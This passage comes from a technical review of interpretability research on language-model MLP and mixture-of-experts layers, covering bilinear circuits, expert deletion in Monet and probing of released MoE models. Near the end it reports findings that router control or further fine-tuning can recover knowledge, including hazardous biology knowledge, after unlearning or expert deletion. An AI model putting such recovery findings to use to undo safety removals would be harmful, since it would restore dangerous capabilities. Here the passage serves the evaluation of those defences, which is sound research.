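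But even when the test covers weak activations, a neuron can get a high detection score without being monosemantic, because its description can list unrelated things without lowering the score. Suppose half of a neuron's 100 active passages are Korean text and half are academic citations. Given the description "Korean text", a perfect scorer would correctly classify 50 of the active passages and all 100 inactive ones, for an accuracy of 75%. With "Korean text or academic citations", the accuracy would be 100%. The raters of SoLU neurons, by contrast, had to find a single rule or category.

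Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages also makes a description look more precise than it would be on ordinary text. Suppose only 1% of ordinary passages activate a neuron, and the scorer classifies 90% of both active and inactive passages correctly. Only about 8% of the passages it labels active would then activate the neuron, because inactive passages are far more common.

Detection also tests descriptions only against whole passages, so it can miss errors about which token activates the neuron. A description such as "cooking" might score well for a neuron that responds only to the word "apple" in recipes. A related test called fuzzing checks whether particular marked tokens fit the description. Such evaluation choices account for most of the variation in automated interpretability scores, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). We therefore shouldn't compare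 MoE-X's accuracy with scores from other papers, although comparisons within the same experiment are safer.

Even a description that perfectly predicts when a neuron is active may not explain what the neuron does. For example, OpenAI notes that a neuron that responds to full stops could make the model begin the next word with a capital letter or help it count sentences. Bricken and colleagues tested this by asking Claude to use its descriptions of neurons and SAE features to predict which tokens each one makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found little or no evidence that neurons had the causal role that GPT-4's descriptions implied.

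## Circuits read from the weights of small language models

A good label describes when a neuron or feature is active, but not how the model computes it. To explain the computation, researchers look for a circuit, the part of the network that builds the feature from earlier ones. Pearce and colleagues claim that people can read such a circuit directly from the weights of a bilinear layer, without approximating the layer.

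Circuit research on ordinary models usually relies on one of two approximations. The first uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Suppose a unit computes n·s, the product of two features' strengths. When n is 1 and s is 0, the gradient for n is 0, so n looks irrelevant, although s could have no effect without it. When both are 1, multiplying each gradient by its input credits each feature with 1, for a total of 2, though the output is 1. The formula n·s avoids both mistakes. The second approximation is a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the MLP block with sparse features. Pearce and colleagues warn that both approaches depend on a dataset and may work poorly on other kinds of text.

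### A circuit for "not good"

Their main example comes from the six-layer TinyStories model, which has about 33 million parameters. Its task was easier than most language modelling because the stories are simple and the model used only 4,096 lower-case tokens. Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the MLP blocks and picked out two output features in layer 4. Both are active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The one they call the not-good feature makes words like "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next, and the not-bad feature does the same for "bad", "hurt" and "sad".

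A model needs something like this to finish a sentence such as "The soup was cold. It was not". The cold soup makes a negative word more likely, but after "not" the model should predict a positive one.

Pearce and colleagues computed the interaction matrix Q for the not-good feature and looked at the 15 pairs of input features with the strongest effects. Features for negation words had strong positive interactions with sentiment features that make negative words more likely. (The paper once calls these sentiment features positive, but they promote negative words.) Neither kind had much effect without the other. One feature for positive words interacted with negation in the opposite direction. All these interactions were much larger than typical ones, which had a standard deviation of 0.004.

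This is the logical AND from the section on the algebra of bilinear layers, where the product x₁x₂ had eigenvalues of ½ and −½. The matrix for the not-good feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Let n be the strength of negation and s the strength of negative sentiment. If their directions were perpendicular and lay exactly halfway between the two eigenvectors, the eigenvectors would contribute

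0.62 (n + s)²/2 − 0.66 (n − s)²/2

| Context | n | s | Positive eigenvector | Negative eigenvector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation only | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negative sentiment only | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Negation and positive sentiment | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

In the last row, positive sentiment is treated as the opposite of negative sentiment. In that context the model should activate the not-bad feature instead, which the same two eigenvectors can also explain. The two output features point in almost exactly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975), and reversing an output direction flips the sign of every eigenvalue but leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The SAE probably needs two features for what is really one direction because its feature strengths can't be negative.

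Pearce and colleagues also checked the labels without using the input SAE. They took two vectors, the direction that separates "bad" from "good" in the model's output weights and the MLP block's input when the text is only "not", and projected them onto the two eigenvectors. Each vector fell close to the matching group of SAE features.

### What the two eigenvectors leave out

The contribution of these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the not-good feature's activation, and 0.76 on tokens where the feature was active. The two eigenvectors therefore account for about 44% of the variation overall and 58% on those tokens (the squares of the correlations). This is a lot for two directions out of 512, but it leaves much of the feature's behaviour unexplained.

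The weights suggest something similar. Pearce and colleagues compared the eigenvalues with those of a random symmetric matrix whose entries had the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation was the 0.004 given above, the random eigenvalues would lie between about -0.18 and 0.18, so the two outliers are very unlikely to be noise. But a standard deviation of 0.004 also implies that the outliers account for only about a fifth of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so the other 510 eigenvectors, though individually weak, could matter together.

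The circuit also covers only one layer. It starts from negation and sentiment features that earlier layers have computed. When the model processes "not", for example, the MLP block can use the sentiment of the preceding words only because attention has moved that information to that position. The evidence for the circuit consists of weights, labels and correlations. Pearce and colleagues did not remove the circuit to test whether the model stopped predicting "good" after "not".

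They say that they cherry-picked this circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues that methods for extracting circuits from weights, including those used in this work, are powerful when researchers already know which behaviour they want to explain, but that none has produced a global account of what a model contains.

### Approximating many features

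Pearce and colleagues tested whether other features have a similarly simple structure. They used the TinyStories model and two models with 162 million and 335 million parameters, trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text. In each model, they took the SAE features of an MLP block about two thirds of the way through and measured how well the top eigenvectors predicted each feature's activation on tokens where it was active. They left out the other tokens because noise dominates the small values there.

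The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two. The approximation was usually good for strong activations, and low correlations occurred mostly among weakly active features.

A feature can depend on more than one thing even when a single eigenvector fits it well. In the table above, the positive eigenvector alone gives 0.31 when one feature is present and 1.24 when both are, so it would correlate well with an AND. The test involved no labels, so it doesn't show whether people can understand the eigenvectors. It also lacked a comparison with the best linear function of the input. If a linear function predicted the activations nearly as well, the pairwise interactions would matter less than the results suggest.

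### How much depends on the SAE

The results also depend heavily on how long the SAE has trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of one MLP block in the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before. They then approximated the features with two eigenvectors each:

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
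| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

"Loss recovered" measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the block's output. The first and last SAEs were similar on this measure and on reconstruction error, but the mean correlation more than tripled. The language model's weights did not change.

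The algebra may explain this. The interaction matrix of a sum of two output directions is the sum of their interaction matrices. If each of these matrices has two large eigenvalues, their sum will usually have four, and two eigenvectors will approximate it poorly. An SAE that hasn't yet separated the two directions therefore makes the layer's computation look more complicated than it is.

If this explanation is right, the SAE moves towards directions with a simple interaction matrix even though nothing in its training directly rewards them. It learns only from the block's outputs and never uses the weights that produced them. The result is encouraging because it suggests that such directions are natural units of the layer's computation. However, when two eigenvectors approximate a feature badly, researchers can't easily tell whether the model computes the feature in a complicated way or the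 SAE needed more training. The usual measures of SAE quality barely help, since they had almost stopped improving while the correlation was still rising. Even after the longest run, the mean correlation with two eigenvectors was lower than the 0.65 reached with one eigenvector in the main test. This may be partly because the SAEs in this experiment had four times as many features per dimension.

In deep models, the analysis depends on data as well as weights, because the output directions come from SAEs, which are trained on data. Pearce and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation of their method.

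Riggs describes a related limit in the comments on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. If researchers add a vector to a bilinear model's activations to change its behaviour, they can calculate from the weights how the vector interacts with itself and with any other known direction, but not how it interacts with a particular text, because the weights don't contain the text.

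### Circuits made of selected linear neurons

The sgatlin layer can be analysed without an SAE. Once the router has selected neurons for a token and given each a weight, the layer is a linear map, which Schug calls the token's circuit. "Circuit" here means everything the layer does at one token, which is a looser use than in the negation example, where it meant the steps behind a particular behaviour.

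Schug studied these circuits in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. The router's weights determine the circuit, so he compared circuits by the cosine similarity of their lists of weights. For example, if two tokens each select two neurons with equal weights and share one neuron, the similarity is 0.5. He recorded the lists for every token in 128 stories that the model had not trained on.

He first plotted the circuits of the 100 most common tokens on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar circuits close together. In the second layer, punctuation marks had their own clusters, forms of "to be" sat together, and character names were close to pronouns. The tokens explained only some of the clusters.

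Next, Schug took a new story about a big dog named Max and looked up the ten most similar circuits for each token in the third layer. For "dog", the closest matches were other dogs, followed by a bunny, kittens, a cat and a mouse. The name "Max" matched other names, and "he" matched "he" and then "she". For "wore", even the closest circuits were quite different from its own and came from unrelated words.

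These suggestive matches have simpler explanations. The tenth match for "dog" was a robot, and "named" was among the model's two most likely next tokens after each of the ten matched words. The circuit may therefore help the model introduce a character's name rather than represent animals. For "big", four of the matches were identical to within rounding error, apparently because those stories open with the same words as the new one. A model that processes text from left to right must do the same computation on identical openings.

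Tokens with similar residual stream vectors will tend to select similar neurons, as in other expert layers. Looking up the most similar of these vectors might therefore have produced the same animals and names. Schug doesn't report this comparison, so it's unclear how much the circuits add to what the residual stream already contains.

His last experiment tested whether the circuits affect the model's predictions. He collected nouns and adjectives that often occur together in the training stories, as in "The turtle was slow". He then gave the model two prompts, such as "The turtle was" and the same words with another noun, and replaced the router's weights in the first with those from the second. The neurons still received the first prompt's activations, but the model now used the neurons it would have selected for the other noun. Let m be the model's preference for the first noun's adjective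 over the second's, measured in the scores that enter the final softmax. The effect of the swap is

(m after the swap − m for the first prompt) / (m for the second prompt − m for the first prompt)

An effect of 0 means the swap did not change the preference, and an effect of 1 means it changed the preference as much as replacing the whole prompt. If m is 3 for the first prompt and −2 for the second, and the swap lowers m from 3 to 2, the effect is 0.2.

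Schug found only moderate effects. Swaps at the noun had more effect than swaps at the last token, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it processes the noun. The second layer mattered most, but swapping the weights in all four layers had a much larger effect than swapping them in any single layer. Schug suggests that the effects were moderate because the model also stores these simple facts elsewhere, for example in its token embeddings.

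The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the choice of neurons affects the answer. But it doesn't identify which of the selected neurons connect "turtle" with "slow", or what the rest of the circuit does. The negation study explains one feature in much more detail, while the sgatlin study provides better evidence that its circuits affect the model's output. Neither study traces a behaviour from the input text to the prediction.

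### Similar methods for ordinary models

Researchers can also analyse the weights of ordinary MLP blocks, but only approximately. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the quadratic function that best approximates a plain or gated block. Researchers can then apply the same eigenvector analysis to this function. The method requires no SAE or retraining, but it assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, or a mixture of normal distributions, whose means and covariances are known.

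For a single ReLU with a standard normal input u, the best quadratic is about 0.2 + 0.5u + 0.2u². It accounts for about 97% of the variance, but it is much less accurate for unusual inputs:

| u | ReLU(u) | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.4 |

Belrose and Rigg report that their quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a digit classifier. They chose handwritten digits partly because a mixture of normal distributions describes them well. Language is likely to be harder. If its features are rare and strong, the approximation may be worst on the inputs that matter most for understanding a feature.

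*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 learned components and uses them to study a known circuit, which completes sentences with the right person's name. In one attention head, a component that is active on names works together with another that is active on the tokens following names. Removing the pair suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. This example concerns attention, which was already easier to understand than MLP blocks, but it shows that weights can sometimes be analysed without redesigning the model.

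The methods differ in how much they take from data:

| Method | Exact from the weights | Needs data or assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear classifier with one layer | Output directions, interaction matrices, eigenvectors | Examples to check the interpretation |
| Bilinear layer in a deep model | Interaction matrix and eigenvectors for a chosen direction | SAEs to find directions, text to label and check them |
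| sgatlin | The matrix that each neuron contributes | Text to find out which neurons the router selects, and other texts for comparison |
| Quadratic approximation of an ordinary block | Nothing, unless the block is already quadratic | Mean and covariance of the inputs, and an assumed distribution |

### No analysis above a billion parameters

Pearce and colleagues conclude that weight-based interpretability is viable "even for large language models". The largest model they analysed had 335 million parameters, and they measured how well eigenvectors approximate its features but did not describe a circuit in it. No weight-based analysis of a bilinear language model with more than 1 billion parameters appears to have been published. Riggs trained models of about 500 million parameters but left interpreting them for later. The language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared across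 training was far smaller and had no MLP blocks.

Tarasov and colleagues consider the popularity of gated blocks the main practical obstacle, because it means that anyone who wants a bilinear model has to train one from scratch. Converting an existing model, as was done with TinyLlama, may take less compute, but Pearce and colleagues reported only the converted model's loss. Repeating the two-eigenvector test on that model, with well-trained SAEs, would show whether its features are as simple as those of models that were bilinear from the start.

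## Interventions: changing a component and watching the behaviour

Researchers can test a label for a neuron, expert or eigenvector by changing the model. If an expert's label is correct, removing the expert should weaken the labelled behaviour and little else, and activating it on other inputs should produce that behaviour. A correlation is weaker evidence, because an expert can be active whenever a behaviour occurs without contributing to it.

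Interventions can mislead too. Most large changes make a model worse at everything, so researchers need to compare each one with a similar change elsewhere in the model. And if two experts do the same job, deleting only one of them may have no effect even though the job matters.

### Masks that turn other digits into a 3

Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors of their bilinear digit classifier to build adversarial masks, which are patterns that can be added to an image to make the model mistake it for a chosen digit. They calculated the masks from the weights, without doing any training or running the model.

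Using an eigenvector for 3 as the mask would also activate some of the eigenvectors for other digits, because they overlap. Suppose an eigenvector for 3 is a = (1, 0) and one for 8 is b = (0.6, 0.8). Adding a to an image raises its match with a by 1 and its match with b by 0.6. Adding m = (1, −0.75) instead raises the match with a by 1 but leaves the match with b unchanged, because 0.6 − 0.8 · 0.75 = 0. The pseudoinverse, which extends the matrix inverse to matrices that aren't square, gives such a mask for each eigenvector in a set. Pearce and colleagues used the top ten positive eigenvectors. The resulting mask doesn't look like a 3, although the eigenvector does.

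Masks from the top three eigenvectors lowered the classifier's accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and made it output "3" more often. Shuffling preserves a mask's strength but destroys its pattern, so the pattern must matter. But a shuffled mask resembles random noise, and training had made this model robust to noise. Masks for other digits would have been a stricter comparison.

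Part of the result also follows from the algebra. If v is the eigenvector and λ its eigenvalue, adding α times the mask changes the eigenvector's contribution from λ(v·x)² to λ(v·x + α)². With v·x = 1 and α = 2, the contribution grows from λ to 9λ. With v·x = −1, it stays at λ, so the same mask doesn't work equally well on every image. The experiment tests whether the change in contribution is enough to change the answer, but not whether a person's description of the eigenvector, such as "the top stroke of a 5", is correct.

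The masks were more informative about overfitting. In a classifier trained without added noise, some eigenvectors had large weights at the edge of the image, on pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of examples. Pearce and colleagues restricted a mask to these pixels and could still mislead the model. The weights revealed a weakness that ordinary test images would rarely expose, and the mask confirmed that it affected the model's answers. Adding noise to the training images removed the edge patterns, but shifting, rotating or blurring the images did not.

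### Deleting Monet's experts by subject

The main interventions on language models come from Monet, which builds 262,144 experts from shared halves. Park and colleagues masked groups of experts in the 1.4-billion-parameter model so that they no longer contributed to the output. They then tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they sorted into 14 domains.

They assigned an expert to a domain if its routing probability there was at least twice its probability in any other domain. For example, an expert with a probability of 4% on biology and 2% on law counts as a biology expert, but one with 4% and 3% has no domain. About a third of all experts received a domain. The groups ranged from 11,045 experts for "Other" to 118,407 for history, counted across the model's six sets of routed layers.

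On average, deleting a domain's experts lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points in that domain and by 0.2 points in the others. The largest drop was 5.5 points, in chemistry. In all 14 cases, the targeted domain lost more than the others did on average, though it wasn't always the worst affected. Deleting the computer science experts lowered accuracy by 1.1 points in computer science but by 1.8 in business and 2.1 in engineering.

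Small differences between domains mean little. Engineering has only 145 questions, so the 4.1-point drop after deleting its own experts is only six more wrong answers. The consistency across domains is stronger evidence than any one result.

However, most of the knowledge remained. Before any deletion, the model averaged 35.2% across the domains, compared with 25% for guessing. Deleting a domain's experts removed only about a quarter of that advantage. In mathematics the model scored only 25.3% before deletion, so there was almost no measurable knowledge to remove.

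### Comparisons with other models

Park and colleagues ran similar tests on Gemma 2 2B with SAEs, on OLMoE and on a Llama-style model about the size of Monet. The table averages the results over the 14 domains:

| Model | Accuracy before | Change in targeted domain | Change in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 35.2% | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2, compared with the original model | 43.4% | −4.2 | −4.0 |
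| Gemma 2, compared with the model after splicing in SAEs | 39.5% | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| OLMoE | 43.1% | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Llama-style model | 35.5% | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Monet had the most selective losses, but the comparison with SAEs is misleading. Park and colleagues measured Gemma's losses relative to the original model, so these losses include the damage from splicing in the SAEs. Splicing alone lowered scores by 3.9 points on average. Suppressing a domain's features then lowered them by only another 0.3 points in that domain and 0.1 elsewhere, so suppression removed hardly any knowledge, perhaps because the criterion picked the wrong features. Adding only the edit to the original activations would have avoided the splicing damage.

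In OLMoE, no expert met the twofold rule in any domain, so Park and colleagues instead deleted the experts that most often ranked as the most active in a domain. This criterion can select experts that are active on all kinds of text, which could explain some of OLMoE's losses in other domains. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn about this problem in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* and subtract each expert's frequency on general text before choosing.

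Park and colleagues blame polysemantic experts for OLMoE's failure to meet the twofold rule, but an expert can have a clear function that isn't tied to an exam subject. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) conclude in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts in ordinary MoE models tend to specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Such an expert could be useful in mathematics, physics and economics, and would fail the rule.

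Park and colleagues also suppressed a larger share of the Llama-style model, an average of 6% of its neurons per domain compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts. They interpret the higher share as a sign of entangled features, but suppressing more of a network would also tend to do more damage. An informative test would adjust the number of suppressed units until each model lost the same share of its knowledge in the targeted domain, then compare the losses in other domains.

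### Deleting a programming language

The effects were much larger in CodeMonet, a version of Monet trained on code. Park and colleagues used the twofold rule to find experts for six programming languages. They measured pass@100, the share of programming problems that the model solves at least once in 100 attempts:

| Deleted experts | Share of all experts | Score in that language before | After | Average change in other languages |
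|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6% | 31.6% | 1.1% | −1.1 |
| C++ | 4.1% | 27.4% | 12.2% | −1.8 |
| Java | 5.2% | 28.7% | 8.4% | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 11.1% | 30.4% | 21.3% | −1.4 |
| Lua | 3.1% | 17.0% | 1.2% | −0.6 |
| PHP | 3.4% | 28.2% | 1.6% | −1.1 |

Deleting the Python experts lowered the Python score by 30.6 points and the scores for other languages by 1.1 points on average. Deleting another language's experts lowered that language's score by 9.1 to 26.6 points. The Java deletion had the worst side effect, a 5.3-point drop on Python. JavaScript lost the smallest share of its score when its own experts were deleted, although it had by far the most, so the number of experts in a group is a poor guide to how much the group matters.

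These results are the best evidence that Monet's experts divide up knowledge in a way people can use, but they don't show that the model lost the ability to solve the problems. In the published examples, the model without Python experts was given the start of a Python function and continued it with something other than Python. For a function that returns the length of a string, it wrote a C-style main function, and in another case it wrote shell commands for starting a web server. A correct method in the wrong language would fail the test, so the deleted experts may mostly have controlled which language the model wrote. Asking the model to describe a solution in words, or to translate one from another language, would help to show whether it had lost the ability to solve the problems or only to write the solutions in Python.

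### Deleting experts linked to toxic text

To reduce toxic output, Park and colleagues correlated each expert's routing probability with toxicity scores and deleted the experts whose correlation exceeded a threshold. They then gave the model about 1,200 difficult prompts and generated 25 short continuations of each. Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the most toxic continuation, averaged over prompts. The results below are for toxic prompts:

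| Correlation threshold | Experts deleted | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 0.795 | 92.6% | 47.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.767 | 90.9% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 0.657 | 76.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.05 | 14.4% | 0.552 | 56.4% | 46.7% |

Deleting 4.1% of experts reduced toxicity without changing the average over eight benchmarks. Deleting 14.4% reduced it further but lowered the benchmark average by 1.1 points and the score on HellaSwag, the test of choosing a plausible continuation, by 3.5 points. The model still produced toxic text for more than half of the toxic prompts. On ToxiGen, a second set of prompts, deleting 5.4% of experts lowered the toxicity score for hateful prompts from 0.642 to 0.504, and deleting 15% lowered it to 0.430.

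The deletion clearly affects behaviour, but "toxic expert" is a doubtful label. A correlation of 0.1 means that toxicity accounts for only 1% of the variation in an expert's routing probability. Even the four experts that Park and colleagues present as examples had correlations of about 0.32 to 0.35. One responds to "idiot" and another to censored swear words. But a third responds to "damn", often in harmless phrases such as "pretty damn good looking", and the fourth responds to diseases and their prevention.

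Park and colleagues don't report what happens after deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts. That control matters more here than in the domain tests, where the other domains provide a comparison. A model that has lost a seventh of its experts may write less coherent text, which could itself lower its toxicity score. Multiple-choice benchmarks might not detect the loss of coherence.

### What deletion shows about single experts

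These experiments show that large groups of Monet's experts contribute more to some abilities than to others. Park and colleagues present the results as evidence that the experts are monosemantic, which is a stronger claim. Even the smallest domain group contained more than 11,000 experts. If each expert in the biology group responded to several unrelated things within biology, deleting the whole group could still damage performance on biology and leave law intact.

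The twofold rule doesn't exclude experts with several meanings either. One expert that Park and colleagues list under biology is active on passages about extinction and species, but also on tortoiseshell buttons, tortillas, tortured souls and "couture". It seems to respond partly to biology and partly to fragments of spelling. Another biology expert responds much more consistently to plants and animals. Deleting the whole group at once can't show this difference.

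The rule also provides no independent evidence for Park and colleagues' claim that the groups contain "mutually exclusive" knowledge. It assigns an expert to a domain only if the expert's routing probability there is at least twice that for every other domain, so no expert can belong to two groups. The selective drops in accuracy are still evidence of some separation.

A direct test would delete one expert at a time. If expert 73,329 in the second routing group represents American states, deleting it should make state names less likely where they are correct and barely change other predictions. Researchers could compare the effect with that of deleting an equally active expert with a different label. They could also increase the expert's weight in unrelated text and check whether state names become more likely. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the removal of knowledge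 and that their criteria for choosing experts were basic.

### Can deleted knowledge return?

No independent group appears to have repeated Monet's deletion experiments or tested whether further training restores what they removed. It might, because deleting an expert mostly blocks a combination of weights and leaves the weights themselves in the model. Each half of an expert is shared by 512 experts, so its weights remain in use unless all 512 are deleted.

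Research on other MoE models suggests that this distinction matters. *Unlearning* means training a model to lose particular knowledge. According to *GRIP* (2026), ordinary unlearning can make the router avoid the experts that hold the knowledge without removing it from them. Someone who can control the router may then recover it. *GRIP* also says that changing one expert leaves the knowledge in others. *SEUF* (2024), by contrast, found that unlearning only the most relevant expert worked better than unlearning several. The findings may be compatible, because *SEUF*'s result partly reflects how much the model's other abilities suffer, whereas *GRIP* addresses whether the knowledge can still be recovered.

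Jin and colleagues tested a more deliberate form of separation on released MoE models. They added eight experts to each layer and trained the models so that hazardous biology or cybersecurity texts updated only the new experts, while general text updated only the original ones. In one model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%. Monet's toxicity experiment lacks this random-deletion control, which shows here that the loss of accuracy depends on which experts are deleted.

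But 64.3% is still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Even the experts trained to hold this knowledge held only part of it, and the rest remained in the original experts, attention and other shared weights. Jin and colleagues needed another round of unlearning on the remaining weights to lower the score to 29.6%.

They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, without the life-science subsets. The score rose from 29.6% to 55.0% in Intern-S2, and from 32.4% to 42.8% in another model, Qwen3.5. The increase in Qwen3.5 was much smaller than with a standard unlearning method, where the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, the removable experts were present during the fine-tuning and could absorb updates related to biology. Jin and colleagues deleted them only afterwards, as a developer might when preparing a model for release, so the experiment doesn't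 test what happens when someone fine-tunes a released model that already lacks those experts.

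## Observation of released models that were not designed to be read

Developers already use expert layers for efficiency, so any gain in readability would come with no added drawback. Released models also set the baseline that the other redesigns must improve on. Three papers at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, measured how readable the MLP blocks in released models are.

### Looking for a concept in a few neurons

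Herbst and colleagues compared six MoE models with six dense models, which have ordinary MLP blocks. They used k-sparse probing, which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had applied to dense models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. The method trains a simple classifier on only k neurons to predict whether a token has some property, such as being a LaTeX superscript. The property is easy to find in the model if one neuron is enough, but the information is spread out if it takes 64.

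To choose the k neurons, the method compares each neuron's average activation on tokens with and without the property, and keeps the neurons with the largest differences:

aⱼ = |mean of hⱼ with the property − mean of hⱼ without it|

Herbst and colleagues tested 58 properties: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX elements, 20 code elements and 10 simple text features, such as starting with a capital letter. For each, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which had the property. They trained classifiers on three quarters of the tokens and calculated F1 scores on the rest. They did this for every layer, and in MoE models for every expert, then reported the best result in the whole model.

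The main comparisons paired models that use similar numbers of parameters per token:

| MoE model | Experts per layer (active) | Neurons per expert | Neurons in the whole model | Dense partner | Neurons in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 (8) | 1,024 | 1.0 million | OLMo-1B | 0.13 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 (8) | 768 | 4.7 million | Qwen3-4B | 0.35 million |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 65 (4) | 1,536 | 4.7 million | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.23 million |
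| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 (2) | 14,336 | 3.7 million | pythia-12b | 0.74 million |

The MoE models scored higher than the dense models on nearly every property, and their lead was largest when the classifier could use only one neuron. Herbst and colleagues show the averages only in graphs, whose scale runs from about 0.80 to 1.00, so the average gap is about 0.2 at most. Even in dense models, the best single neuron averaged roughly 0.8 or more.

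The MoE models that use a smaller share of their experts per token scored higher. Mixtral, which uses a quarter, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth. This agrees with the toy models in which more experts meant less superposition.

MoE models also store more parameters than the dense models they were paired with, which could explain why their neurons were clearer. Herbst and colleagues therefore compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model with about as many parameters in total, and found that OLMoE's neurons were still clearer. They concluded that sparse routing, rather than size, was the main reason.

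### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

OLMoE still has about three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B, and in the four pairs above, the MoE model has 5 to 20 times as many as the other model. As in the chess tests, having more neurons to choose from raises the best score, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sparse routing from that of width.

A more serious problem is that Herbst and colleagues describe balancing the sample before restricting it to the tokens that the router sent to each expert, not after. The restriction makes sense, since an expert has no effect on other tokens, but it can leave the sample unbalanced. Suppose 90% of the sampled tokens that reach one expert are superscripts. A classifier that ignores the neurons and always answers "superscript" then has an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on the balanced sample for a dense model. Picking the best expert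 for each property would favour such cases. Models with sparser routing also tend to have more experts to pick from, so this problem could produce part of the trend with sparsity. Testing the dense models on the same subsets of tokens would show how much of the gap remains.

A perfect score with one neuron shows that a property has its own neuron, but that neuron may not be monosemantic. If a neuron responds to every superscript and also to all Korean text, which makes up 1% of the other tokens, its F1 score for superscripts is still about 0.995. Most of the 58 properties are simple enough to find with a text search, so the results provide little evidence about abstract concepts.

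The models in each pair differ in more than their routing. For example, Pythia-12b uses GeLU, while Mixtral uses SwiGLU. Mixtral also has much larger experts than the other MoE models, and it is the only model that Herbst and colleagues ran with weights rounded to 8 bits. They did not control for training data or training length. Further probing of released models can't separate these causes, because that would take dense and MoE models trained on the same data and differing only in the number of experts. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' chess tests, where the ordinary MoE did better than the dense model. This makes a real advantage for experts plausible, but doesn't show how large it is on ordinary text.

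### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then argued that people could skip the neurons and interpret each expert as a single module. A router may select an expert that contributes almost nothing, so they measured an expert's activity by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖. For each expert, they took the 40 snippets where its activity peaked highest from a sample of 2 million tokens. They gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, 20 of these snippets and the next tokens that the expert made more likely, and it wrote a label of up to 12 words. The model then used the label to classify ten more of the expert's top snippets and ten snippets from other experts in the same layer.

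Herbst and colleagues labelled roughly 1,100 experts in three models, and most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. Besides the expert that closes LaTeX brackets, OLMoE has one that completes role-playing game jargon and makes "Damage" more likely in text about combat. They concluded from these labels that experts have narrow tasks and do not specialise in broad subjects or particular tokens.

To support this without labels, they grouped the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens. They then measured how far each expert's distribution over the clusters differed from its layer's average, once for the tokens the expert receives and once for the tokens it promotes. A score of 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap.

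| Expert in OLMoE | Received tokens, 10 clusters | Received tokens, 5,000 clusters | Promoted tokens, 10 clusters | Promoted tokens, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

In late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which Herbst and colleagues took as evidence of narrow tasks. But smaller clusters tend to raise the score for any expert. Suppose an expert promotes only "}" while its layer promotes "{" and "}" equally often. The score is 0 if both brackets are in one cluster and 0.31 if they are in separate ones. The difference between the tokens an expert receives and those it promotes is more informative. The bracket expert receives an ordinary mixture of tokens but promotes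 an unusual mixture, which suggests that the tokens it promotes describe it better than the tokens it receives.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labels predict an expert's effect on new text. They chose 30 random experts in OLMoE and used each expert's label to write 20 test sentences. For example, an expert that completes idioms should be active on the second "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and make "room" more likely. They then ranked all the experts in the layer by how much each directly raised the score of the target word. In most cases, the labelled expert was among the top eight.

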